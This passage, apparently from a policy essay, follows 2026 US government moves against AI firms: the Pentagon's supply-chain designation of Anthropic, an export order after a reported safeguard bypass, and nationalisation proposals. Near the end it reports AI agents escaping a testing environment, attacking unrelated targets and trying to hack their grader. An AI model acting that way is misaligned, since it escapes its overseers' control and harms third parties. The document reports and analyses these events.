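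Hegseth had told Amodei that he had other suppliers, but they were not yet doing the same work. The Decoder's *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge* relays a Bloomberg report that Claude was then the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) repeats a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. Hegseth had both labelled Claude a national security risk and required Anthropic to keep supplying it.

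### What the Pentagon believed

The government's written reasons come almost entirely from a four-page memorandum that Michael signed on 2 March, three days after the two posts. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations, as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, attacked the Pentagon through the press, and questioned the use of its technology during active operations.

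Little of this held up in the district court. The government withdrew its claim that Anthropic could access a model once the Pentagon was running it. The "approval role" Michael described referred to a meeting in December 2025 at which, he said, Anthropic told officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. The questioning was a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to another contractor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that he had no objection to that use of Claude. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," which is hard to reconcile with a real expectation of sabotage.

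Pentagon officials thought Claude was useful and did not want a supplier to limit its use. That is enough to explain what the Pentagon did, without any of the three beliefs about AGI. The officials would have had the same quarrel with the owner of a satellite network who refused to let the army use it for targeting. They knew how good Claude was because their own staff used it, and they could more easily do without Anthropic because OpenAI was willing to sign.

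Policy advocates feature in these events mostly as people whom officials disliked. Hegseth's January memorandum on AI strategy included a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism". In his post of 27 February he accused Anthropic of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism, the movement that has funded much AI safety work. The government also included an essay by Amodei warning of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" in the file it compiled to justify the designation. Officials had heard at least some of the advocates' case and took it as a sign that Anthropic was an opponent.

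Like safety researchers, Michael described advanced models as black boxes that may contain hidden behaviour, but he used this to argue for removing a safety limit. He feared that the Pentagon would lose control over its supplier.

If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, the state would have set the terms on which a private company supplied its main product, a clear case of soft nationalisation. The ban gave the state no new control over Claude, and the Pentagon ended up with less access to it. The ban was more powerful as a threat, because few companies could survive if every military contractor had to stop dealing with them. Officials could use such a threat to get terms they could not negotiate as an ordinary customer. It failed against Anthropic, but other AI companies now know that they may face a similar ban if they refuse.

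### Two courts and the same facts

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. The California court suspended one designation on 26 March and the government appealed, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026). On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

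| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
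| Procedure the Pentagon skipped | Made the designation unlawful | Made no difference to the result |
| Effect on the designation | Court set it aside | Stays in force |

Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, in violation of the First Amendment. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but not that it could impose sweeping penalties on a supplier that criticised it. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

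Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the judges in Washington held that the law before them is broader than the one Lin applied and does not require hostile intent. On their reading, the way Anthropic trained Claude could be a risk in itself if it might limit operations. They did not say that Lin had misread her statute. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at a government agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin had considered what appears to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had promptly helped to fix the problem. Karen LeCraft Henderson, the dissenting judge in Washington, thought that the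 law before her court also requires malice.

The two courts also differed over updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Lin found that nobody can update Claude in place, and that Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Her description makes sabotage look unlikely, though testing may not catch everything a developer could hide in a model.

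Many outsiders took Anthropic's side in Washington, including 149 former judges, employees of OpenAI and Google, and Dean Ball, who had led the writing of Trump's AI plan. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the judges would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

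Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reports on another filing, in which a think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon by citing Anthropic's own statements about the threat from the most advanced models. If a company tells the government that its technology may endanger the world, the government's allies can argue that the company should not set the terms for using it. Even a correct warning can therefore strengthen those who want power over the company that gave it.

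Despite the designation, Anthropic went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion. The next day, Michael said on CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk because it refused what the Pentagon needed, such as battlefield management and weapons development. His list is longer than the two limits in Lin's account of the negotiations. The appeals court's ruling may matter more to other companies than to Anthropic. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could now use a law aimed at hostile or compromised suppliers against any American company whose restrictions get in its way.

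### Altman and Karp on nationalisation

The dispute led the heads of other AI companies to talk openly about nationalisation. Futurism reports that Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, which sells software to the military, told a technology summit that if Silicon Valley expected to take everyone's white-collar jobs and also turn its back on the military, it was foolish not to expect "the nationalization of our technology". Elon Musk replied online that this was a good point.

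In the same weeks, Altman said that AGI might be better as a government project, but added that it "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". He was giving an old opinion about who ought to build AGI, though Futurism presents the remark as a sign that he expected nationalisation. The journalist Casey Newton thought that Altman did not want a takeover, at least for now, and that a deal between OpenAI and the Pentagon might ease some of the pressure on the whole industry.

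Karp predicted that voters who lose their jobs and generals who can't get what they want would together push the state to take over, and neither group would have to believe in AGI. His own company already cooperates with the military, so he also had a commercial reason to tell his rivals to do the same. Neither man reported what any official intended, so their remarks are evidence of what executives feared or favoured in March 2026. Newton's co-host, Kevin Roose, worried that the Pentagon dispute was an "early dress rehearsal" for nationalisation. That is a fair description of the threat to use the Defense Production Act, but less so of a ban on using the company's product.

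### Mythos and the turn to review

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, complained of a "doomer industrial complex". By May 2026 the administration was discussing an executive order to set up a working group of officials and technology executives, which might lead to formal government review of new models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, citing the New York Times, describes this as the revival of a Biden-era idea that Trump's officials had mocked. (The writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed that month to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models.

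Platformer attributes the change to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. According to Lin's order, Anthropic briefed senior officials in several agencies before it let any outsider use the model. On 7 April it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Ten days later Amodei discussed cooperation with senior White House officials. Around the same time the National Security Agency began using Mythos, and Platformer reports that it was looking for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

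Officials first heard a warning from the company and could then check it with their own staff, which gave them better evidence than Congress had about Japanese computers in 1983. The episode also fits Herd's expectation that governments notice what AI can do when it affects national security. But Anthropic also had a product to promote when it warned officials, and its briefing did some of what advocates usually try to do. These events don't show how soon the agencies would have understood Mythos without the briefing.

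Officials learned that one model, Mythos, could find and exploit software flaws unusually well. Michael told CNBC in May that this ability made Mythos "a separate national security moment", distinct from his dispute over contract terms. Someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away could hold the same view of Mythos, so officials did not need to believe that AGI was imminent. They probably did need to believe that the model had some limited strategic value, since a hostile state could use it against American banks or power stations. The reasons Platformer reports do not include loss of control.

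As a result, one group of officials was removing Anthropic's models from the government while another was trying to get Mythos into more agencies. The White House also opposed the company's plan to increase the number of organisations with access to Mythos from about 50 to 120. It cited security, and also said that Anthropic might not have enough computing power left to serve the government, which the company denied. The second reason has nothing to do with safety. The government wanted priority over other customers and, unlike most customers, could discourage the company from selling to them.

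This was a mild form of soft nationalisation. The companies took part voluntarily, and the presidential order that followed in June kept participation voluntary. Anthropic later announced that it was extending Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, so the White House's objection did not become a lasting veto. Still, a company that has just watched the government ban a competitor may not feel entirely free to refuse an invitation to submit its models. Platformer reports that critics also fear the administration would use reviews to hold back models it considered "woke" or to extract favours. Trump had called Anthropic "woke" about ten weeks earlier.

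### The export order of 12 June

Anthropic launched two successors to its first Mythos model in June. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Pulls Back Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Models* (2026), only members of Project Glasswing could use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 was open to the public. Fable 5 had safeguards that sent questions about hacking, biology and a few other subjects to an older, weaker model. The company said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Because the two models were closely related, the public release depended heavily on those safeguards.

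Three days after the launch, the government used export-control law to order Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic disabled the models for everybody because it could not reliably tell in real time which users were foreign, according to Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Stan thinks this was the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

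Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, objects that the letter cited national security but gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration, which it found exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other companies' models could find without any bypass. Before launch, testers including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards and found no method that defeated them broadly. The company argued that if officials withdrew a model for such a narrow fault, no developer could release anything.

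Anthropic's statement is the main source for the government's reasons, and Anthropic had a strong interest in making the bypass look trivial. It says officials believed the method was a security risk and gave the company only verbal evidence. Officials may have known more than they shared, and a letter describing the weakness in detail could have helped others exploit it. If a bypass might turn a public model into something close to a restricted one, a short suspension while experts checked was a defensible precaution.

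The terms of the order are harder to defend on those grounds. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, American criminals could have kept using Fable with the bypass unrepaired, while the company's foreign engineers could not have opened the model to repair it. Officials also suspended Mythos 5, which was not available to the public and was not affected by the reported bypass. These terms make more sense if officials chose export controls because the law was available and quick to use. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of such controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

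Anthropic did not name who had told the government about the bypass. It could have been a government tester, an outside researcher or a competitor, each with different motives. Officials' broader belief that this kind of model was dangerous had come partly from Anthropic, which had spent two months explaining why it restricted Mythos. The company then had to convince them that a weakness in a related model's safeguards hardly mattered. As in May, the fear was about computer security, and an official could have signed the order without expecting AGI.

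The suspension was temporary. In its statement, Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access. The terms on which officials lifted the order would be the best evidence of what they had wanted. If they waited for Anthropic to fix the bypass, they were treating the model as a defective product. If the company convinced them that the bypass was harmless, they had acted too soon. A concession on another subject, such as the Pentagon's contract, would suggest that they had used the order as leverage.

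The export order came closer to soft nationalisation than the government's other actions in these months. Anthropic kept its shares, its staff and its model weights, but for a time it could not decide who used its best products. Officials could stop Fable, but they could not direct what Anthropic built next. Cowen cites stopping Fable as the easy part of running AI. Foreign customers also lost the model because of a decision their own governments had no part in.

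### Asking for a power to block releases

Some advocates want the state to be able to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic also wrote on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the order had met none of these conditions. An advocate might conclude that the abuses of 2026 came from the lack of a proper law, and that Congress should pass one.

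The Pentagon dispute makes that harder to believe. The law in the California case already had safeguards, including a required written finding that no less intrusive measure would do. Hegseth signed such a finding, but Lin found nothing in the record about what alternatives anyone had considered. Anthropic won a temporary injunction in just over three weeks but waited almost six months for a final ruling. In Washington, the judges excused the Pentagon's failure to follow the procedure required by the second law. A developer that earns much of its money from a model in the first few months after release could win such a case and still lose most of the model's value.

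The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's safeguards removed, and in June other officials suspended a model because they thought its safeguards were too weak. A single office with authority over releases would face both kinds of pressure. If it could refuse a model on grounds as loose as "trust", which the government finally relied on in California, a future secretary could hold up a release until the company accepted his contract. This is a reason to define that authority specifically, and perhaps to give it to a body that does not also buy AI for the armed forces.

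An advocate could instead ask for an emergency suspension that lapses after, say, ten days unless officials show the company their technical evidence and an independent panel agrees that the danger is serious. The government could still act on a Friday evening, but it would have to give its reasons by the following week, and a minister who wanted a different concession from the company would have less time to get it. This rule would have helped Anthropic in June but not in February, when the government was acting as an angry customer and the dispute was not about releasing a model. Limiting the government's power as a buyer would need a separate law, which the advocate would have to ask for as well.

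Asking the government for nothing offers less protection against state control than it seems to. In both actions, the executive repurposed laws written to deal with foreign saboteurs and exported goods, and no advocate first had to convince it that AGI was coming.

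## Proposals in 2026 for public ownership of AI companies

In its two actions against Anthropic, the US government tried to control an AI company in which it owned no shares. By June 2026 politicians of very different views were also discussing whether the public should own part of the industry. On 1 June Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told the Senate that the public should take half the stock of the largest AI companies. Four days later, President Trump said his team would "look into" giving Americans a stake, and that the economic views of his voters and Sanders's "aren't that far apart". Buntz (2026) points out in *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* that Trump had signed an order on reviewing new models and another on military AI that same week.

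Sanders talked about jobs, privacy and the wealth of a few billionaires, while Trump talked about how much money there was to share. Neither argument depends on AGI being close.

### Sanders's bill

On 18 June Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would impose a tax that companies pay in their own shares. Each company would have to create new shares and give them to the Treasury until the government held exactly half of every class of stock, even if the company's own rules forbade it. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique of the bill from the American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 rather than hand over 50 of its existing ones.

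The tax would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10^25 calculations. A maker of warehouse robots could owe half its stock even if it had never trained a large model. A company whose AI sales rose from $199 million one year to $201 million the next would go from owing nothing to owing half its stock.

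Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI work. Google, for instance, would have to separate its AI models from the search engine that uses them. Taken literally, the bill would also stop any company outside AI from owning part of an AI company, so Microsoft could not keep its shares in OpenAI.

The shares would go into a public fund under a new Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes "a list of bipartisan names provided by Congress", but in the bill the Senate majority leader draws up the lists for four seats and the Speaker of the House for the other three. If one party controlled both chambers, its leaders would write every list. They would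 still have to consult the other party's senior committee members on five of the seats, and no party could have more than four commissioners.

The commission would vote the fund's shares and choose directors for each company's board. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it chose could pursue these goals even at the other shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for it. Loss of control would presumably count as a public safety issue, but the bill does not mention it or AGI.

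### What the fund would own and control

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion has a billion shares, each worth $1,000. It creates another billion shares and gives them to the fund. Since no money has come in, the firm is still worth about $1 trillion, but each share is now worth about $500. The fund holds shares worth about $500 billion, and the original owners have lost the same amount. They would lose more if investors disliked having the government as a partner.

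Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever the company later issued shares, including to employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. If a company worth $1 trillion raised $50 billion to build data centres, its value would rise to $1.05 trillion, and the fund's half would be worth $525 billion. The new investors would want shares worth the $50 billion they paid, which would leave the original owners with $475 billion, having lost another $25 billion to the fund. AI companies raise money so often that this could matter to them nearly as much as the first transfer of shares. A company could avoid this by borrowing instead, but it would then have to pay interest whether or not its models sold.

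With exactly half the votes, the fund could block a merger or any other decision that needs a majority of all shares, but could not approve one alone. In practice it would usually have more power, because some private shareholders don't vote. If the owners of 80 percent of the private shares voted, the fund could outvote them by a billion to 800 million. Under the usual American rules for electing directors, it could then fill the whole board. A founder who controlled 60 percent of the votes through special shares would be left with 30 percent, because the fund would receive half of those shares too.

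Sanders wants these votes to give the public "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful uses of AI (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). But shareholders don't vote on whether to train a model. The commission would have to elect directors willing to stop the managers, and those directors would depend on the same managers to tell them what a model could do.

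The bill would let Congress spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs, on direct payments and services such as health care. The fund's stake in the $1 trillion firm would provide about $25 billion of that a year. The payments could not require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. The private owners hold as many shares as the fund and would receive the same dividend per share, so the firm would have to pay out about $50 billion a year.

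*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, promises a first payment of more than $1,000 a person on this basis. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, so the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many of them are unprofitable. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government Stake In OpenAI*.

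The senator's office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if share prices fell. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it could not lose an investment. But half of the lost value would have belonged to the government, and people who had come to rely on the payments would notice the loss.

### OpenAI's 5 percent

OpenAI has discussed a much smaller stake. According to unnamed sources in a Financial Times report, carried by The Irish Times as *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), Sam Altman suggested that each leading American AI company put 5 percent of its shares into a public fund. The idea was based on Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a dividend. The talks were "conceptual", a deal might need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta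 would agree.

At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, a 5 percent stake in the company would be worth $42.6 billion. If the fund paid out a twentieth of that each year, every American would get about $6. Even a 5 percent stake in every company that Sanders wants to tax would pay only about $100 a person, a tenth of what he promises.

OpenAI might gain more from the arrangement than the public would. The Irish Times reports that the company hoped giving the government a financial stake would win the administration's support and clear political obstacles, at a time when officials had held up new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman had first raised the idea with the administration in early 2025, before these delays, but they gave him another reason to pursue it. Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake* reports that officials lifted the June restrictions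 on Anthropic's models after the company agreed to additional security measures. This suggests that officials were worried about the reported bypass and were not using the order to get something unrelated. Still, after seeing Anthropic's models restricted, OpenAI might well want the government to share in its profits.

In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders argue that AI companies offer shares because they expect each dollar of stock they give up to bring back more than a dollar in favourable policy.

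Kalash, who wants public stakes to be small and passive, has the same worry. He thinks a stake of 1 to 5 percent could be "political insurance" for a company, costing it less than harsh regulation or a forced break-up. But he also thinks the public has a fair claim on companies that use public computing power, energy support or defence contracts. India's government, for example, has reportedly considered taking a small stake in Sarvam AI, which its national AI programme has supported. Kalash would add returns besides equity, such as cheap computing for universities and AI tools for hospitals.

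Even a passive stake could drive away a company's foreign customers. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, whom Buntz quotes, predicted that nobody would trust an American AI company partly owned by the US government, just as Americans distrust China's Huawei. A fund without voting rights couldn't order a company to spy on foreigners, but foreign customers would have to trust that it couldn't.

### Ackerman's case for taking the companies

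Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the government to take full ownership of AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), published on 30 October, he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that "oligarchs" must not control. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so he replied on 2 November, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take over the companies. He considers this a question of sovereignty, meaning whether the public or a few rich men will hold such power.

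Several of his premises come from the companies and their staff. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he saw more than a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". As Ackerman says, the prediction that AI will eliminate large numbers of office jobs is central to the profits the industry's supporters expect.

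He also cites a draft law that Anthropic promoted, which would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. Ackerman describes this as permission to kill up to 50. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. Anthropic had asked for a limited power to stop dangerous models, and Ackerman used that request to argue for seizing the company. A few weeks earlier, the think tank that backed the Pentagon in court had used Anthropic's warnings in a similar way, but for nearly the opposite purpose.

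Ackerman himself believes the companies' owners can't be trusted, which leaves him unsure what to make of the warnings. He wonders whether the laboratories are building an extinction machine, committing fraud, or both. If it is mostly fraud, the government would have no weapon to seize and would be taking over expensive data centres and their debts.

His legal route is also doubtful, because the Defense Production Act does not normally let the government seize companies or take goods without payment. The Constitution also requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, and investors valued Anthropic alone at almost $2 trillion in November. A reader of Schneier and Sanders's essay raised the same objection to the Sanders bill. The bill might survive a challenge that confiscation would not, because it takes the form of a tax, but no court has ruled on a tax like it.

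A more serious difficulty is that seizure would give the technology to the commander-in-chief of the security state, and Ackerman dislikes the way AI is becoming part of that state. In February Hegseth threatened to use the same Act to get Claude without its limits, which he would not have needed to do if the government had owned Anthropic.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) makes a narrower proposal, for public ownership if investors lose faith in the two companies. The government could then run the models for public benefit, as it has fostered space and telecommunications technology. Compensation would be far lower after a collapse, but whichever government was in office would still own the companies.

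For a firm worth $1 trillion, the main proposals compare like this:

| Proposal | Public share | Value | Votes | What the owners get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% | $500 billion | Half, with seats on the board | Nothing |
| OpenAI's suggestion | 5% | $50 billion | No published terms | Political goodwill, perhaps |
| Kalash's passive fund | 1–5% | $10–50 billion | None, or capped | Public support they already receive |
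| Ackerman's seizure | 100% | $1 trillion | All | Nothing |

### The case against any public stake

Adam Thierer rejects all of these plans in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026). He calls full ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft", and thinks both rest on the belief that AI is too important to leave to competition. In his view, nobody knows in advance which designs or uses of AI will prove valuable, and competition among many firms reveals which do. He argues that officials who co-owned the firms would inevitably decide which of them deserved support and which methods to develop, and that these choices would also affect speech, because people increasingly read and write through AI systems. To raise revenue or prevent harm, he says, a government can use broad taxes and general rules.

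This is a strong argument against the Sanders bill, which would place political appointees in every large AI company and instruct them to put public goals above commercial ones. The American Action Forum adds that even the private directors might change their votes out of fear of the government. Customers might also start choosing AI companies for their relations with the White House rather than the quality of their products.

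This argument is weaker against Kalash's proposal. A fund with a 3 percent stake and no votes doesn't choose any company's technical methods, so it would not be soft nationalisation by the definition used here. Thierer's trust in trial and error also assumes that people can correct the errors. Someone who thinks an advanced system might permanently escape its makers' control will want it checked before anyone tries it, though a general safety rule could require that check without public ownership.

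Politics would still affect AI if the government owned no shares in AI companies. Four days after Thierer's essay appeared, officials used an export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

Some people close to Trump also opposed government intervention, but for competitive reasons. In May David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg called the president to argue that a 90-day government review of new models would slow American labs in the competition with China. Trump cancelled the signing of the review order hours before the ceremony, and the version he signed in June asked companies for at most 30 days. Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude, was asked in September whether the government should own AI companies. "I hope not," he said, according to BOL News' *Pentagon's Emil Michael urges Trump administration to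 reject government stakes*. He added that people were spreading fear about AI in ways that could lead to decisions favouring established companies.

### When the regulator is also an owner

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* (Leddy) that the federal government could not stay neutral if it owned these companies. It already buys from them, taxes them and investigates them, and it can sue, prosecute or subsidise them.

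Suppose a safety agency wants to delay the $1 trillion firm's next model by six months, and investors expect the delay to reduce the firm's value by 10 percent, or $100 billion. A public fund with a 5 percent stake would lose $5 billion. With half the shares, it would lose $50 billion, and the amount Congress could spend each year would fall from $25 billion to $22.5 billion. If an agreed pause cut the value of every AI company by 30 percent, Sanders's $1,000 payment would fall to $700. The government already gains from AI profits through ordinary company tax, so this conflict between safety and revenue would not be entirely new. But households would notice a smaller cheque more than a fall in tax revenue, which goes into the general budget.

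Sanders says Americans must be able to slow AI down, and he later introduced a separate bill to ban superintelligence. But the yearly payments from his fund would give them a reason not to slow it down.

The bill also makes a joint slowdown harder, because it forbids the commission to use its votes in any way that "has the effect of coordinating" how competing companies behave. Without this rule, a single owner with half the votes in every laboratory could, in principle, tell them all to stop at once, as someone worried about a race would want. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the rule, since every director would have the same instructions. Advocates of a pause should worry instead that a company could use the rule to challenge a joint pause in court and win.

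Advocates who call for public ownership for safety reasons would need allies, most of whom would want something else. Trade unions might support the bill to protect jobs, a treasury minister to raise revenue, and a general to get directors who never refuse a military contract. They could all back the same law and then disagree about how to use it. A later Congress could also leave the fund in place and amend the list of goals, for instance by replacing "public safety" with "national competitiveness".

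### Would the safeguards work?

Kalash proposes the most complete safeguards. A separate fund would hold the shares, so that no ministry that regulates or buys AI would also own them. He would limit the fund's votes and allow it only independent directors with a purely financial task. The companies would remain subject to competition law, liability and safety rules, and would get no automatic rescue.

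Non-voting shares would prevent a minister from giving orders through the boardroom, though he could still contact the company directly. They would also remove the only part of public ownership that might make AI safer. A passive fund would share money, but an advocate worried about loss of control would gain nothing from it except perhaps goodwill. Directors with a purely financial task would be even less likely to vote for a delay than directors under Sanders's proposal.

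Sanders relies more on disclosure. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter and report each year on what its directors had done. This would help voters see open political interference. But the yearly report could omit confidential company information, which would probably include the results of testing an unreleased model.

Both Kalash and Sanders rule out rescues. Sanders's bill would ban using the fund's money to save a failing AI company. But Congress could still vote to pay for a rescue with other money, and the Pentagon could keep a company in business with a large contract. Members of Congress would be under pressure to vote for a rescue because every voter would have $1,000 a year at stake.

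Diversification would reduce the conflict more reliably. OpenAI's version of the fund would invest in a wide range of assets. If AI shares made up a tenth of such a fund, a 30 percent fall in their price would reduce its value by only 3 percent. To diversify, though, the fund would have to sell most of the AI shares it received, and it would lose any votes that came with them.

Others would raise the money through taxes instead of public ownership of AI companies. In a June essay quoted by Roll Call, Dario Amodei suggested that taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could fund a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. Schneier and Sanders prefer an energy tax, along with AI models that the government builds for public use. Both kinds of tax would still bring in more as the industry grew, but an energy tax would at least make each additional data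 centre more expensive to run. Neither would let officials stop a dangerous model. Advocates who want officials to have that power would have to ask for it in a safety law, so that legislators knew they were voting for it.

By early December the government had announced no stake in OpenAI, and Roll Call had judged in June that Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Trump may still return to the idea, since his administration took 10 percent of Intel in 2025 and he reportedly said in May 2026 that he should have asked for more.

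## Warnings to national leaders in autumn 2026, and what governments did

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. That autumn, the heads of the companies building such agents asked governments to help them slow down. President Trump got the companies to sign a voluntary accord, created a task force and agreed to a hotline with China, but he refused to slow AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence.

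### The breakouts and the September warnings

In July OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI and other companies later disclosed more breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that independent researchers had found some of them first.

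On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons why companies should improve their models more slowly. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents behaved like a fanatical group, attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the system that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

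He thought earlier calls to slow down had made little sense. In 2023 models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers would have learned little from extra time to study them. The models of 2026 could do both, and he believed that studying them for a year or two would greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that its employees have, as some banks do with supervisors. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei said they would need the government's help with some of this for legal reasons, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian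 ones.

An official could find support for all three beliefs about AGI in this essay. Amodei wrote that AI was speeding up and that its makers might lose control of it, but he also promised that companies could slow down together without giving up America's lead. A reader who cared only about the lead could agree with that part and ignore the rest.

Other people were warning politicians too. Employees of AI companies had written a letter in July, and Geoffrey Hinton briefed members of Congress. On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council (Associated Press). Anthropic also warned investors, in its draft prospectus for selling shares to the public, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves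 from lawsuits, so this warning is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe than a decision that required some sacrifice would be.

### A voluntary accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the four layers of control that each company promised to set up. The company would monitor what its models can do and make sure they do not hack anything unintentionally. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, and an outside auditor or evaluator would check it again. An independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure the problems were fixed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Palantir's Alex Karp attended the meeting but did not sign.

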